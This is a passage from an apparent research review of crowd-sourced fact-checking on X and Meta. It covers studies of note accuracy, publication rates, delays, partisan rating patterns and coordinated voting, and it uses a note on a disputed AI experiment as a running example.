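No group in that experiment saw an explanation from experts. Phan Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, compared crowd notes with expert fact-checks in a small study of 102 X users in August 2024. They wrote six posts about homelessness, four of them false, and followed each with a fact-check that looked like either a Community Note or a post from Reuters Fact Check. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief in the false posts fell from 55.0 to 47.4 with notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 with Reuters. Willingness to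 retweet them fell by only 2.4 points with notes and 0.9 with Reuters.

Phan Vu and Saling describe crowd and expert fact-checks as equally effective, but with about 50 people in each group, their study could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no group that rated the posts twice without seeing a fact-check, so some of the fall in ratings may come from answering the same question again. The researchers wrote both sets of fact-checks themselves, so they tested whether readers care about the source of sound information, not whether crowds and experts produce equally sound information.

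Both studies used verifiable claims. Drolsbach and colleagues attached checks only to verifiably misleading posts, and Phan Vu and Saling took their facts from government bodies and homelessness organisations. Neither study tested an interpretation that specialists dispute.

### Merging rival notes

Many proposed notes go unpublished because they sound partisan or cover only part of the story. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, tried to reuse the helpful material in them. For each post, a language model combined the proposed notes into 100 candidate notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicted how a random panel of contributors would rate each candidate, and X's scoring method turned the predictions into a score. The Supernote was the highest-scoring candidate that passed checks on length, links and neutral wording.

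The researchers then asked 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing note on the same post, without saying which was which. Each person judged 12 posts from a pool of 100. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time and rated its helpfulness 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for the existing note. In a follow-up with 20 people, Supernotes beat randomly chosen candidates 61.5% of the time, so selecting for predicted agreement improved on merging alone.

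The experiment favored Supernotes, though, because it included only posts where the model had predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing note and score above 0.40, X's threshold for publication. When the researchers applied X's formula to the participants' actual ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and existing notes 0.24, so the typical Supernote was an improvement but still would not have been published.

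Participants also rated Supernotes higher for context and sources, but the experiment did not check whether they were more accurate. This matters because Supernotes can present legal interpretations as settled, as in one of the researchers' own examples. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if he won re-election. The Supernote said he had no authority to do so alone, citing a Supreme Court ruling on student loans, and added that his administration was working to keep medical debt off credit reports. The claim about credit reports is a checkable fact about policy, but the claim about his authority is a legal interpretation that extends the student loan ruling to medical debt.

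Merging placed that interpretation beside better-supported claims without testing it. A merged note on the simulated-office experiment could likewise put the correct number of runs next to "the laboratory told the model to do it". Raters who checked the number might then approve the whole note. De and colleagues did not sort their posts by kind of claim, so their results don't show how often this happens.

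### Scientific and technical claims

The closest experiment on scientific claims is one by Bhuiyan and colleagues, which Allen and colleagues describe. Lay ratings correlated highly with expert ratings, but the researchers had deliberately chosen topics with a "high degree of consensus among domain experts". A layperson can do well on such topics by recognising the established view, which isn't possible when specialists are split.

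How well a crowd compares with experts also depends on the kind of expert. Wojcik and colleagues cite one study in which well-informed crowd workers did worse than professional fact-checkers, and another in which a large enough panel of them did better than three expert journalists. They also cite research in which fact-checkers judged online information better than historians with doctorates did, apparently because the fact-checkers left the page to check other sources. Knowing a subject and knowing how to check a source are different skills. An AI researcher might see at once that a test scenario pushed the model towards an act, yet be misled by a misquoted report that a careful lay rater would perhaps catch, even with no idea whether the scenario was fair.

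Notes on technical subjects need both skills. Augenstein and colleagues argue that complex claims about health, science or economics often require expertise that most note writers are unlikely to have, though this is their judgement and not an experimental result. A 2018 Pew poll that Allen and colleagues cite suggests that raters may not always notice the problem. Most Americans in the poll could not reliably distinguish factual statements from opinions, and such raters could easily mistake an interpretation in a note for a reported fact.

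Newer data from X are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) used software to detect persuasion techniques in about two million notes. Notes that the software flagged for oversimplifying causes received slightly better ratings. When a flagged note was randomly paired with an unflagged one, the flagged note was rated higher 11.5 percentage points more often than it was rated lower. The study was observational, so the subject of the notes could explain the gap. Some flagged notes may also have been right, because some false posts do have a simple explanation.

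None of these experiments tested claims on which specialists disagree, and none reported separate results for forecasts. The usual design would not work for contested claims, because they have no agreed expert verdict to compare with the crowd's. Researchers could instead ask specialists from each camp whether a note describes their disagreement fairly, and then test whether lay raters prefer the notes that both camps accept.

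## Platform records on accuracy, coverage and speed

X publishes its notes and ratings, so researchers can also study what contributors do when they choose their own posts and aren't paid to finish. These records contain very little about claims on which specialists disagree. They do show which notes raters bring to a verdict and which they abandon, and a claim about an AI experiment has to go through the same process.

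### How accurate published notes are

In the best-known check of published notes, medical researchers Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego, graded notes about COVID-19 vaccines and reported the results in JAMA in 2024. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, they found 657 vaccine notes among 45,783 from the first year after the worldwide launch. They graded a random sample of 205. The judges included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the judges agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences.

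They rated 200 of the 205 notes (97.5%) entirely accurate, four (2%) partially accurate and one (0.5%) inaccurate. With a sample of this size, the true share of accurate notes probably lies between 94% and 99%. About 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, while 44% cited moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets or fact-checkers. The other 7% relied on blogs, tabloids and similar sources.

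This is a very good record on a subject where doctors largely agree. In *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, Allen and Ayers attribute the accuracy partly to contributors' narrow focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain 5G chips for mind control. Anyone correcting that claim can cite almost any medical authority.

The four notes graded partially accurate are the closest the audit comes to contested technical claims. The judges used that grade for notes that addressed scientifically debated conclusions, so a note about a live scientific dispute apparently could not earn the top grade, however fairly it described the dispute. The audit therefore can't measure how well notes handle such disputes. It does show that published vaccine notes rarely addressed them, either because contributors didn't write such notes or because raters didn't approve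 them. Because the judges graded only published notes, they had no reason to look for accurate notes that stayed hidden or false posts that nobody annotated.

Evidence outside medicine is more limited. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 50 notes rated helpful most often in a year of X's data. They judged that 64% cited a broad range of reliable references. They also found dozens of links to Kremlin-affiliated sites such as RT and Sputnik in notes with Helpful status.

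A note can also appear on an accurate post. Among posts that readers had asked Grok to verify, Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 7.0% of those Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Of the displayed notes on posts judged accurate, 37.4% addressed framing, context or side details rather than the central claim. Most of the others presumably disputed that claim, in which case either Grok or the note was wrong, and the comparison can't show which. Raters seem more suspicious of notes that flag posts Grok judged accurate. These notes drew a median of 79 ratings, 47.8% of them "helpful", compared with 45 ratings and 54.7% for notes on posts it judged inaccurate.

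### What contributors take from professional fact-checkers

Some of this accuracy comes from the work of professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) reviews earlier counts, one of which found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of English notes and 7% of published ones. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es found that X published 8.3% of all proposed notes but 12% of those that cited a professional fact-check. Stewart and colleagues' own analysis of 671,358 notes confirmed that raters find notes with such links more helpful, but the paper describes overall reliance on fact-checkers as minimal.

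*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) cites the study behind the 5% figure but gives the share as around 33%. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of a fact-checking source. Counting links also misses some of the contributors' reliance on fact-checks, because someone who learns from a fact-check that a photograph is old may link to the original photograph instead.

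Fact-checkers tend to pick claims they can settle, and notes on those claims might get good ratings with any decent source. The higher publication rate therefore doesn't prove that a fact-checker's name persuades raters.

Still, contributors would be worse off without professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues report that only 26.7% of the organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network received no money from Meta. When the network asked members how they would respond if Meta ended its partnership, 30% expected to produce fewer fact-checks and 8% thought they might close.

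Contributors who write about a new AI experiment will rarely have a professional fact-check to cite. In the 2022 US midterm elections, the median professional fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared. On the day a laboratory publishes a result, contributors can cite the laboratory's own report and whatever other researchers have already posted about it.

### How many notes and posts miss out

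The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied 1.76 million Community Notes on X for the news agency AFP and found that more than 90% were never published (Chopra, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, July 2025). The publication rate fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025 for English notes, but rose from 3.6% to 7.1% for Spanish ones. One bot-like account submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and X published 3.1% of them.

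The overall publication rate has not collapsed since then, although automated writers have added to the number of notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) covers 857,256 notes, of which X published 91,670 (10.7%) between November 2025 and August 2026. That figure includes notes in other languages, so it doesn't show whether the English rate recovered.

A low rate is not a fault in itself, because many proposed notes are duplicates, NNN arguments or simply bad. Laprevotte tried to separate notes that raters dislike from notes that too few people have rated. Of 529,847 notes that failed only because their intercept was below 0.40, about a third (178,783) had enough approval and lacked only volume. The cause is the penalty that pulls every intercept towards zero. X multiplies it by the average number of ratings per note, which makes it far heavier than the raw weight of 0.15 suggests.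 In effect, each note starts with about nine imaginary ratings that are neither better nor worse than expected:

note intercept = average unexplained approval × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)

"Unexplained approval" is the approval that the scoring formula's other terms do not account for. It averages 0.45 for Note C, which said that the laboratory "told the model to do it". The note would therefore need 72 ratings to reach a score of 0.40, while a note with an average of 0.60 would need only 18. A note with modest but sufficient support thus depends heavily on how many people rate it.

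Among stalled notes at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from qualified raters after the note's first day. All these counts are approximate because Laprevotte's reconstruction of X's scorer reproduces the real one only moderately well.

Publication rates also leave out false posts on which nobody proposes a note. Researchers estimate how many there are by starting with a set of false posts and looking for notes on them. Mantzarlis (2026) reports one such check in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an article for Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

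| Posts in the sample | Share with a visible note | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts fact-checked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 | 3.0% | Mantzarlis |
| The same comparison for X | 20.5% | Mantzarlis |
| X posts that Grok judged inaccurate when readers asked | 7.0% | Wack and Warren |
| 50 popular X posts with false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 | 10% | de la Fuente and colleagues |
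| 50 popular X posts with false claims about who shot at Donald Trump, July 2024 | just over 20% | de la Fuente and colleagues |

The samples differ too much to rank platforms or subjects, but in each, most false posts had no note. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts through notes as it did through its US fact-checking programme, and that its system is still young. Both sides can be right because AFP's journalists and Meta's contributors choose different posts, so the contributors can produce more notes and still miss nearly everything the journalists debunk.

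For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta had published in the month before the US midterms, about 210 a day. Meta reports an average of 240 a day for the programme, and Laprevotte's figures put X at roughly 310 a day worldwide. About a quarter of the notes Mantzarlis collected concerned US politics. Many of the notes, political or not, gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Mantzarlis had to gather them from a data feed behind a public dashboard because Meta, unlike X, does not release rejected notes or ratings. Laprevotte cites a publication rate of 6% for Meta, but outsiders can't verify it or find out why the other 94% were not published.

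Contributors on X also cover a wide range of subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted about 27,000 published notes by subject and found that roughly half concerned entertainment, lifestyle and other soft news. The share is that high partly because notes on polarising subjects are less likely to win approval from both sides, and perhaps also because many of the lighter claims are easy to check.

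### Claims that take effort to check

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested that second explanation within a single subject. They collected 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines on which contributors had proposed notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 Americans. Two people rated each post on how believable the claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check.

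X had displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts that participants considered easiest to check and on 5.0% of those they considered hardest. When the researchers averaged the judgements for each post, they found a note on 10.5% of the easy posts but on only 4.6% of those that were both hard to check and believable, which are the most likely to fool readers.

Contributors wrote just as many notes on the hard posts, so the difference arose during rating. The leading note on the hardest posts received about 25 fewer ratings than the leading note on the easiest, and the people who rated it were no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters were avoiding work rather than disagreeing.

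Losing 25 ratings can keep a note hidden. With 80 ratings, Note C would score about 0.405 and X would display it. With 55 ratings and the same level of approval, it would score 0.387 and its status would remain Needs More Ratings.

The researchers also considered whether the hard posts were true, in which case raters would have been right to leave them alone. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with web access, check all 2,250 posts. It was not significantly more likely to judge the hard ones true, though it took longer to check them.

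Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Participants who judged the same post barely agreed on its difficulty, with a reliability score of 0.075 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Random noise usually makes a relationship look smaller than it is, but the low agreement also leaves some doubt about what people meant by "difficult". Notes on hard posts contained fewer links, and raters more often marked them as missing key points, so some may have deserved to fail. Notes also attract more ratings once X displays them, so some of the gap in ratings may be a result of notes staying hidden rather than the cause.

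Raters can often check even a hard vaccine claim against a health agency's page or a review article, but there may be no such source for a claim about an AI experiment. To check whether the laboratory "told the model to do it", a rater would have to find the instructions the model received, read how the experimenters varied them and compare the results, which could easily take an hour. X gives that rater the same credit as someone who spends ten seconds checking a misdated video.

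Most raters will probably skip such a note, as they seem to have done with the hard vaccine claims, and it will stay in Needs More Ratings. Others may rate it without opening the paper. Wack and colleagues had no record of what raters read, so their study can't show how common this is. Rating without reading would be more harmful than skipping, because a note on an experiment could be published when hardly any of its raters had looked at the experiment.

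Wack and colleagues suggest sending neglected claims to professional fact-checkers, giving more credit for rating difficult notes and alerting raters who know the subject. Alerts would suit AI research well, but X would first have to work out which raters are experts. Extra credit could backfire by attracting people who are good at guessing a note's final status.

### How long a note takes

Reported delays run from six hours to two weeks, largely because researchers measure from and to different points in the process. The medians in the table all exclude notes that never reach a verdict, which are the large majority. *Better with Experience* (2026), a study of health notes, gives a range because the delay varied with the format of the post.

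| From | To | Notes covered | Median | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | First proposed note | Health notes that reached a verdict | 6.1–7.1 hours | *Better with Experience* |
| Proposed note | Verdict, helpful or not | Health notes that reached a verdict | 6.4–7.3 hours | *Better with Experience* |
| Proposed note | Helpful status | All subjects, 2023 to May 2025 | 6.2 hours | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
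| Post | First helpful note | All subjects, 2023 to May 2025 | 15.3 hours | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Post | Visible note | English posts, March 2024 to March 2025 | 15.6 hours | de la Fuente and colleagues |

Readers typically wait about 15 hours for a note, and much of that time passes before anyone has written one, so faster rating could shorten only the part of the wait that comes after.

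Averages are much longer than medians because some notes appear on posts that are already old. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report a mean of 65.7 hours from post to first helpful note. Chopra reports an average of 14 days for 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Old posts probably explain much of the 2025 average too. The median has not fallen in the same way. De la Fuente and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 14.3 hours for the programme's first worldwide year, slightly less than their own figure.

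Notes took longer still during the 2024 hurricanes. The 50 false posts in the ISD sample had more than 111 million views in total. Only five received a visible note, typically 46 hours after the post. ISD calls this figure an average in one place and a median in another, and it is only a rough estimate because it is based on five notes. Half of the remaining posts had at least one proposed note that never gained enough support.

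To find out how much such delays matter, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. X had displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of those, the researchers built a comparison from posts without a displayed note, weighted so that their combined views, likes and reposts matched the post's until its note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from any later difference between the post and the comparison. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and, as expected, found no effect during that hour.

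In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than its stand-in. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were 11.6% and 5.5%. The repost figures imply that about three quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut its total reposts by 24.9%, compared with 12.3% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours, 4.3% for those that took 23 to 47 hours and 0.1% for anything slower. The typical note on X takes 15 hours, which puts it in the 12.3% band, and the hurricane notes came near the end of the 4.3% band. Posts that get notes quickly may differ from other posts in ways the researchers did not measure. X has sped up its software since 2023, but the later medians suggest that this has not shortened the whole process much.

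The delay may also explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no statistically significant fall in likes or retweets when it compared misleading posts from before and after the launch. The paper suggested that notes were arriving after the most viral stage.

Technical subjects have a further disadvantage. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47.4% drop in later reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade reading level. A careful account of an AI experiment is likely to be in the second group.

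Contributors writing a note about a disputed experiment must also choose between speed and quality, unlike those writing about an old photograph. Within 12 hours, few outside researchers will have read the paper, let alone replied to it. A contributor who waits several days for their comments can write a better note, but by then it will do almost nothing to slow the post's spread.

### Notes that disappear again

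About 30% of displayed notes later lose Helpful status. To find out why, Chuai and colleagues compared ratings from the four hours before each note appeared with ratings from the four hours after. Their data run to mid-2024.

The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as X displayed a note. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that lasted. Most of the new ratings were favourable in both groups. But raters whose past ratings usually clashed with those of the note's writer became more negative, and the scoring formula gives great weight to such a split. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window. When the researchers reran the scoring without the opponents' post-display ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

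Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. In support, they found that opponents also turned against notes with high-quality sources. But they did not check whether the lost notes were accurate, and removing a note's harshest critics raises its score whether or not they are right. A bridging system depends on such critics to catch errors that the writer's own side missed.

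The odds of a note disappearing also varied with the subject of the post. Compared with notes on other posts, they were about 31% lower for science, 17% higher for health and 18% higher for politics. The researchers do not say how they classified posts about AI. Notes on a disputed AI experiment might well fare like science notes as long as few people outside the field care about the dispute, and more like health notes once political camps have taken positions.

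### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal would let X publish many of the notes that are held back only because they have too few ratings. It compares the ratings on a new note with those earlier notes had when X published them.

The rule describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint line: how strongly raters on that side supported the note, how strongly they opposed it, how many rated it, and how many of those raters hold views far from the centre. To qualify, a new note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X has already published. It fails if any rejected note did at least as well. It also needs support worth about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify if one more rater were to object as strongly as the rule allows.

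Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 notes in the order they appeared. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. On notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3 hours. The mean is higher because the rule saved the most time on the slowest notes. The median gain is small compared with the typical wait of 15 hours.

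X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters, who are less likely to have sought out the subject. These raters found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X had published and 92.0% for notes that both systems had published. These ratings again measure helpfulness, and Laprevotte did not check the added notes for accuracy. Of the notes added before their status locked, about a third no longer met the rule when the status locked. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published, but harder for a single account to block one.

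Laprevotte's precedents are "evidential rather than topical", meaning that the rule compares patterns of ratings and ignores what the notes are about. A note on a kind of experiment that nobody has run before would therefore have thousands of potential precedents, nearly all on other subjects.

Under the precedent rule, five notes about old photographs could justify publishing Note C if it had done at least as well with raters. The rule would treat equal approval as equally good evidence in both cases, although few of Note C's raters could have checked it. X's fixed threshold also treats approval this way, but the wait for more ratings gives specialists some time to find the note and object, and the precedent rule would shorten that wait.

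The precedent rule could also help good notes on difficult subjects. Suppose only 20 people read an AI paper closely enough to rate a careful note about it, and nearly all of them, from both sides, approve. X's formula might leave the note waiting indefinitely for more ratings, whereas the precedent rule could publish it. But the rule can't distinguish those 20 people from 20 others who just liked how the note sounded.

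Laprevotte suggests that a later version could give more weight to precedents with similar wording. New technical claims would have few close precedents, because notes on AI and technology are a small share of the total.

Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two notes are equally accurate. "The laboratory told the model to do it" may be true of one experiment and false of the next. If raters approved that sentence in a note on the first experiment, their approval would count as a precedent for publishing it in a note on the second.

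## Partisan robustness and manipulation

Withstanding partisanship can mean stopping one side from publishing notes that only its own members accept, or still publishing a true correction that one side dislikes. Community Notes does the first fairly well but has a much weaker record on the second. Both results come from requiring each side's approval, which lets either side block a note.

### How contributors rate the other side

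Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand measured partisanship among contributors during the early Birdwatch pilot. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives their main figures. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a tweet by a Republican as one by a Democrat, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a tweet by a Democrat as one by a Republican. Contributors' ratings of each other's notes were just as clearly partisan.

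| | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who found them helpful | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans who found them helpful | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| Midpoint of the two sides | 54.5% | 65.2% |

Under a plain average, which note scored higher would depend on the party mix of the raters. If Democrats made up 80% of raters, the typical Democratic note would get 72% approval and the typical Republican note 52%. If Republicans made up 80%, the figures would be 37% and 78%.

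Bridging removes that advantage. With the overall mean of 0.3 assumed in the earlier examples, the two kinds of note would have intercepts of about 0.25 and 0.35, whichever party had more raters. Both are below X's threshold of 0.40, so the typical partisan note stays hidden. To be shown, a note that 85% of its writer's side likes would also need approval from 55% of the other side, far more than either party usually gave.

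Rand argued that partisan flagging might do no harm, because each side could end up policing the other's false posts. To test this, the researchers gave professional fact-checkers 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and "at least one" is a lenient standard because fact-checkers often disagree. The test also covered only flagged posts, so it can't show how many misleading posts each side left alone because they came from its own members.

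### Whose posts receive notes

Even if neither side controls the system, the two sides do not each receive about half of the published notes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 English notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

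Republicans wrote 60% of the posts with proposed notes and 70% of those with Helpful notes, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. X published 10.41% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. After the researchers adjusted for topic, follower numbers and similar differences, the odds of publication were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts. Republicans' share of the posts with Helpful notes was highest on health (81.9%), but they also wrote most of those on science (68.8%) and the economy (63.7%).

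Renault and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in how much misleading material the two parties share, and tested two other explanations. The first was that Republicans post more. Democrats still posted more in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, although the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the company.

The second explanation was that most contributors are Democrats who target Republicans. That could explain an imbalance in proposed notes, but Republican raters should then reject the unfair ones and narrow the gap. Instead, the share of notes targeting Republicans rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of published ones.

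This second argument would fail if Republican raters were unusually willing to approve notes against their own side. The Birdwatch figures suggest the opposite, since Republicans approved only 25.9% of Democrats' notes while Democrats approved 43.3% of Republicans' notes. But they come from a small pilot, and the mix of raters has changed a great deal since.

The check on posting volume does not account for how many people saw each post. Posts that more people see are more likely to attract notes. If Republicans' posts reached more people in this period, they would have drawn more notes even if they were no less accurate.

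Deleted posts are another possible explanation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar American gap, with Helpful notes on 12.9% of annotated posts by right-leaning accounts and 8.3% of those by left-leaning accounts. But they could examine only posts that were still online. Worldwide, 33.4% of posts with a Helpful note had disappeared by the time they collected the data, compared with 15.1% of other annotated posts. If left-leaning authors are more likely to delete a post after it gets a Helpful note, the gap will look larger than it is.

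For deletion to explain the whole gap, left-leaning authors would have to delete roughly half of their posts with Helpful notes and right-leaning authors only about a fifth. This rough calculation applies the worldwide deletion rate to the United States and assumes both sides delete other posts equally often. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap.

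*Request a Note* examined 98,685 posts on which readers had requested notes. It found that requests tended towards Democrats' posts, while contributors more often annotated Republicans' posts. Contributors also preferred posts that seemed more misleading and authors with more exposure to misinformation. This fits the explanation favoured by Renault and colleagues, but contributors who dislike Republicans might choose many of the same posts.

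An unequal count of notes is therefore poor evidence that one party has captured the system. Renault and colleagues also conclude that their result undercuts the case Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made against professional fact-checkers. It does undercut the argument that flagging Republicans more often shows fact-checkers are biased, but individual fact-checkers could still be biased in ways that a count of notes would not reveal.

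### A check in 13 countries

All of this depends on X's software finding the politically important division. X developed it in the United States, where one left–right line describes politics fairly well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (Science Advances, 2026) tested the same software abroad. They used all 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings published by 1 March 2025, which came from 1.15 million contributors. After dropping notes and raters with too little data, they refitted X's model to 1.45 million notes.

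The researchers also needed a measure of ideology that was independent of the ratings. People tend to follow politicians they agree with, so the researchers collected accounts that followed at least three members of a national parliament and mapped those accounts by whom they followed. They then used a survey of experts on political parties to identify two directions on the map, one from left to right and one from trust in elites to hostility towards them. Thirteen countries had enough data for the comparison, including Japan, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Mexico, the United States and the larger countries of western Europe.

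Contributors are anonymous, so the researchers could not look up the raters. Instead, they looked at people whose posts had received notes and tested whether a person's position on the map predicted whether X's model placed the notes on their posts above or below zero. Given one person whose notes fell above zero and another whose notes fell below, the map's main political direction ordered them correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

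Using both the left–right and the anti-elite positions raised the average only slightly, from 80.8% to 81.3%. In Japan and Brazil, however, X's axis partly followed attitudes to elites as well as left and right. The software seems to detect whatever mainly divides a country's political accounts, which a bridging system must do to resist capture by one camp.

The published notes are consistent with this. In all 13 countries, they appeared on posts by authors from across the political spectrum. In the United States, contributors also tended to cite news outlets that matched their inferred position. The viewpoint factor of contributors who cited an outlet had a correlation of 0.74 with an independent rating of that outlet's bias.

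The study is good evidence for the first kind of robustness because it shows that the software can distinguish the camps and that no camp is exempt from notes. However, it did not check whether the published notes were accurate.

### Why divisive subjects go under-corrected

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, however, conclude from the same data that if X publishes only notes that both camps approve, it will publish fewer on the subjects that divide them, no matter how accurate the notes are. They compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country, from a month before each vote to a week after.

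| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes reporting scams, fraud or impersonation, the figure was 39%. Prominent political accounts had especially few published notes. Only 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts had a Helpful note, and the share for Kamala Harris's campaign account was below 0.1%. Joe Biden's account shows the same pattern in Renault and colleagues' data, with 13 of 1,011 proposed notes published.

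Low publication rates do not prove that X is hiding good notes, because contributors may write worse notes during elections, when many want to argue with a candidate rather than correct an error. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not grade the hidden notes, so their data can't show whether a given note was a true correction that one camp blocked or a partisan attack that deserved to fail.

Notes that cite professional fact-checks offer a partial answer, since they at least have a serious source. In the United States, X published 21.3% of them, which is well above average but leaves nearly four in five hidden. Some of the hidden notes were presumably duplicates or poor summaries. X published a larger share of these notes from right-leaning contributors (26.9%) than from left-leaning ones (17.6%). This may be because left-leaning raters accept a fact-check more readily when a conservative cites it,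 while right-leaning raters still distrust one cited by someone on the left.

Andreou and Sirivianos found an extreme form of the effect. Of the notes that split raters along the political axis but not along the study's second axis, only 0.45% were published. They also found that 71.2% of notes fall in their own author's political camp, so most notes start at a disadvantage among the raters whose support they most need.

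X could publish more of these notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the share of divisive material left unresolved depends on settings the company chooses, mainly the threshold and the penalties in the formula. Lowering the threshold would let through true corrections that one camp dislikes, but also partisan notes with the same pattern of ratings, because the formula has no information to distinguish them.

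### A false vote count in Los Angeles

An election rumour from June 2026 shows how this works when the facts are not in doubt. Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June. The following night, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative, had received none of them. One of these posts had 4.6 million views.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a screenshot taken during a delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed first added votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, and sixty seconds later added votes for a second group that included Pratt. The screenshot was taken between these updates. Across both, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or the third main candidate, Nithya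 Raman (9,521).

The county's results page was public, and the federal prosecutor for Los Angeles, an appointee of the Trump administration, examined the records and called the claim false. Contributors used this evidence in their notes. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, and the posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim and eight defended it. None of the 60 reached Helpful status, and no correction appeared on any of the posts while the rumour was spreading.

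Too few ratings can also keep a note hidden, but that does not seem to have happened here. NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes that lack ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, and it classed nearly all of these as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. DiResta infers this from the deadlock and did not break the ratings down by political side, but partisanship still seems the best explanation. The rumour had an obvious group of supporters, and Musk had boosted accounts that spread it.

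DiResta chose the case because the system had failed, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but the low publication rates for election notes suggest that it was not isolated. The case also weakens the assumption that opponents can agree on a measurement because a suspicious rater can open the records and count. The rater has to actually open the records and believe them, and people who think officials rigged the count have little reason to trust the county's website.

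A published note on a partisan subject deserves some trust because it has survived scrutiny from people who wanted it to fail, but readers can infer very little from the absence of a note.

### Coordinated voting

Ordinary partisans act separately, each rating the notes they happen to see. An organised group could have more effect by coordinating its ratings to get a bad note published or keep a good one hidden.

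Selvam and colleagues studied the first danger with historical ratings from X. They found that coordinated users could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. So for some notes, a group could fake agreement between opponents without outnumbering everyone else.

That figure applies to the core formula alone. Both X and Meta add components meant to catch abuse and organised groups of contributors, so the share at risk on the live platforms was probably lower. The researchers also developed protections against this kind of false consensus, which X has deployed in its algorithm. Outsiders can check X's code and data for signs that the weakness persists, but they can't do the same for Meta, which keeps its ratings private.

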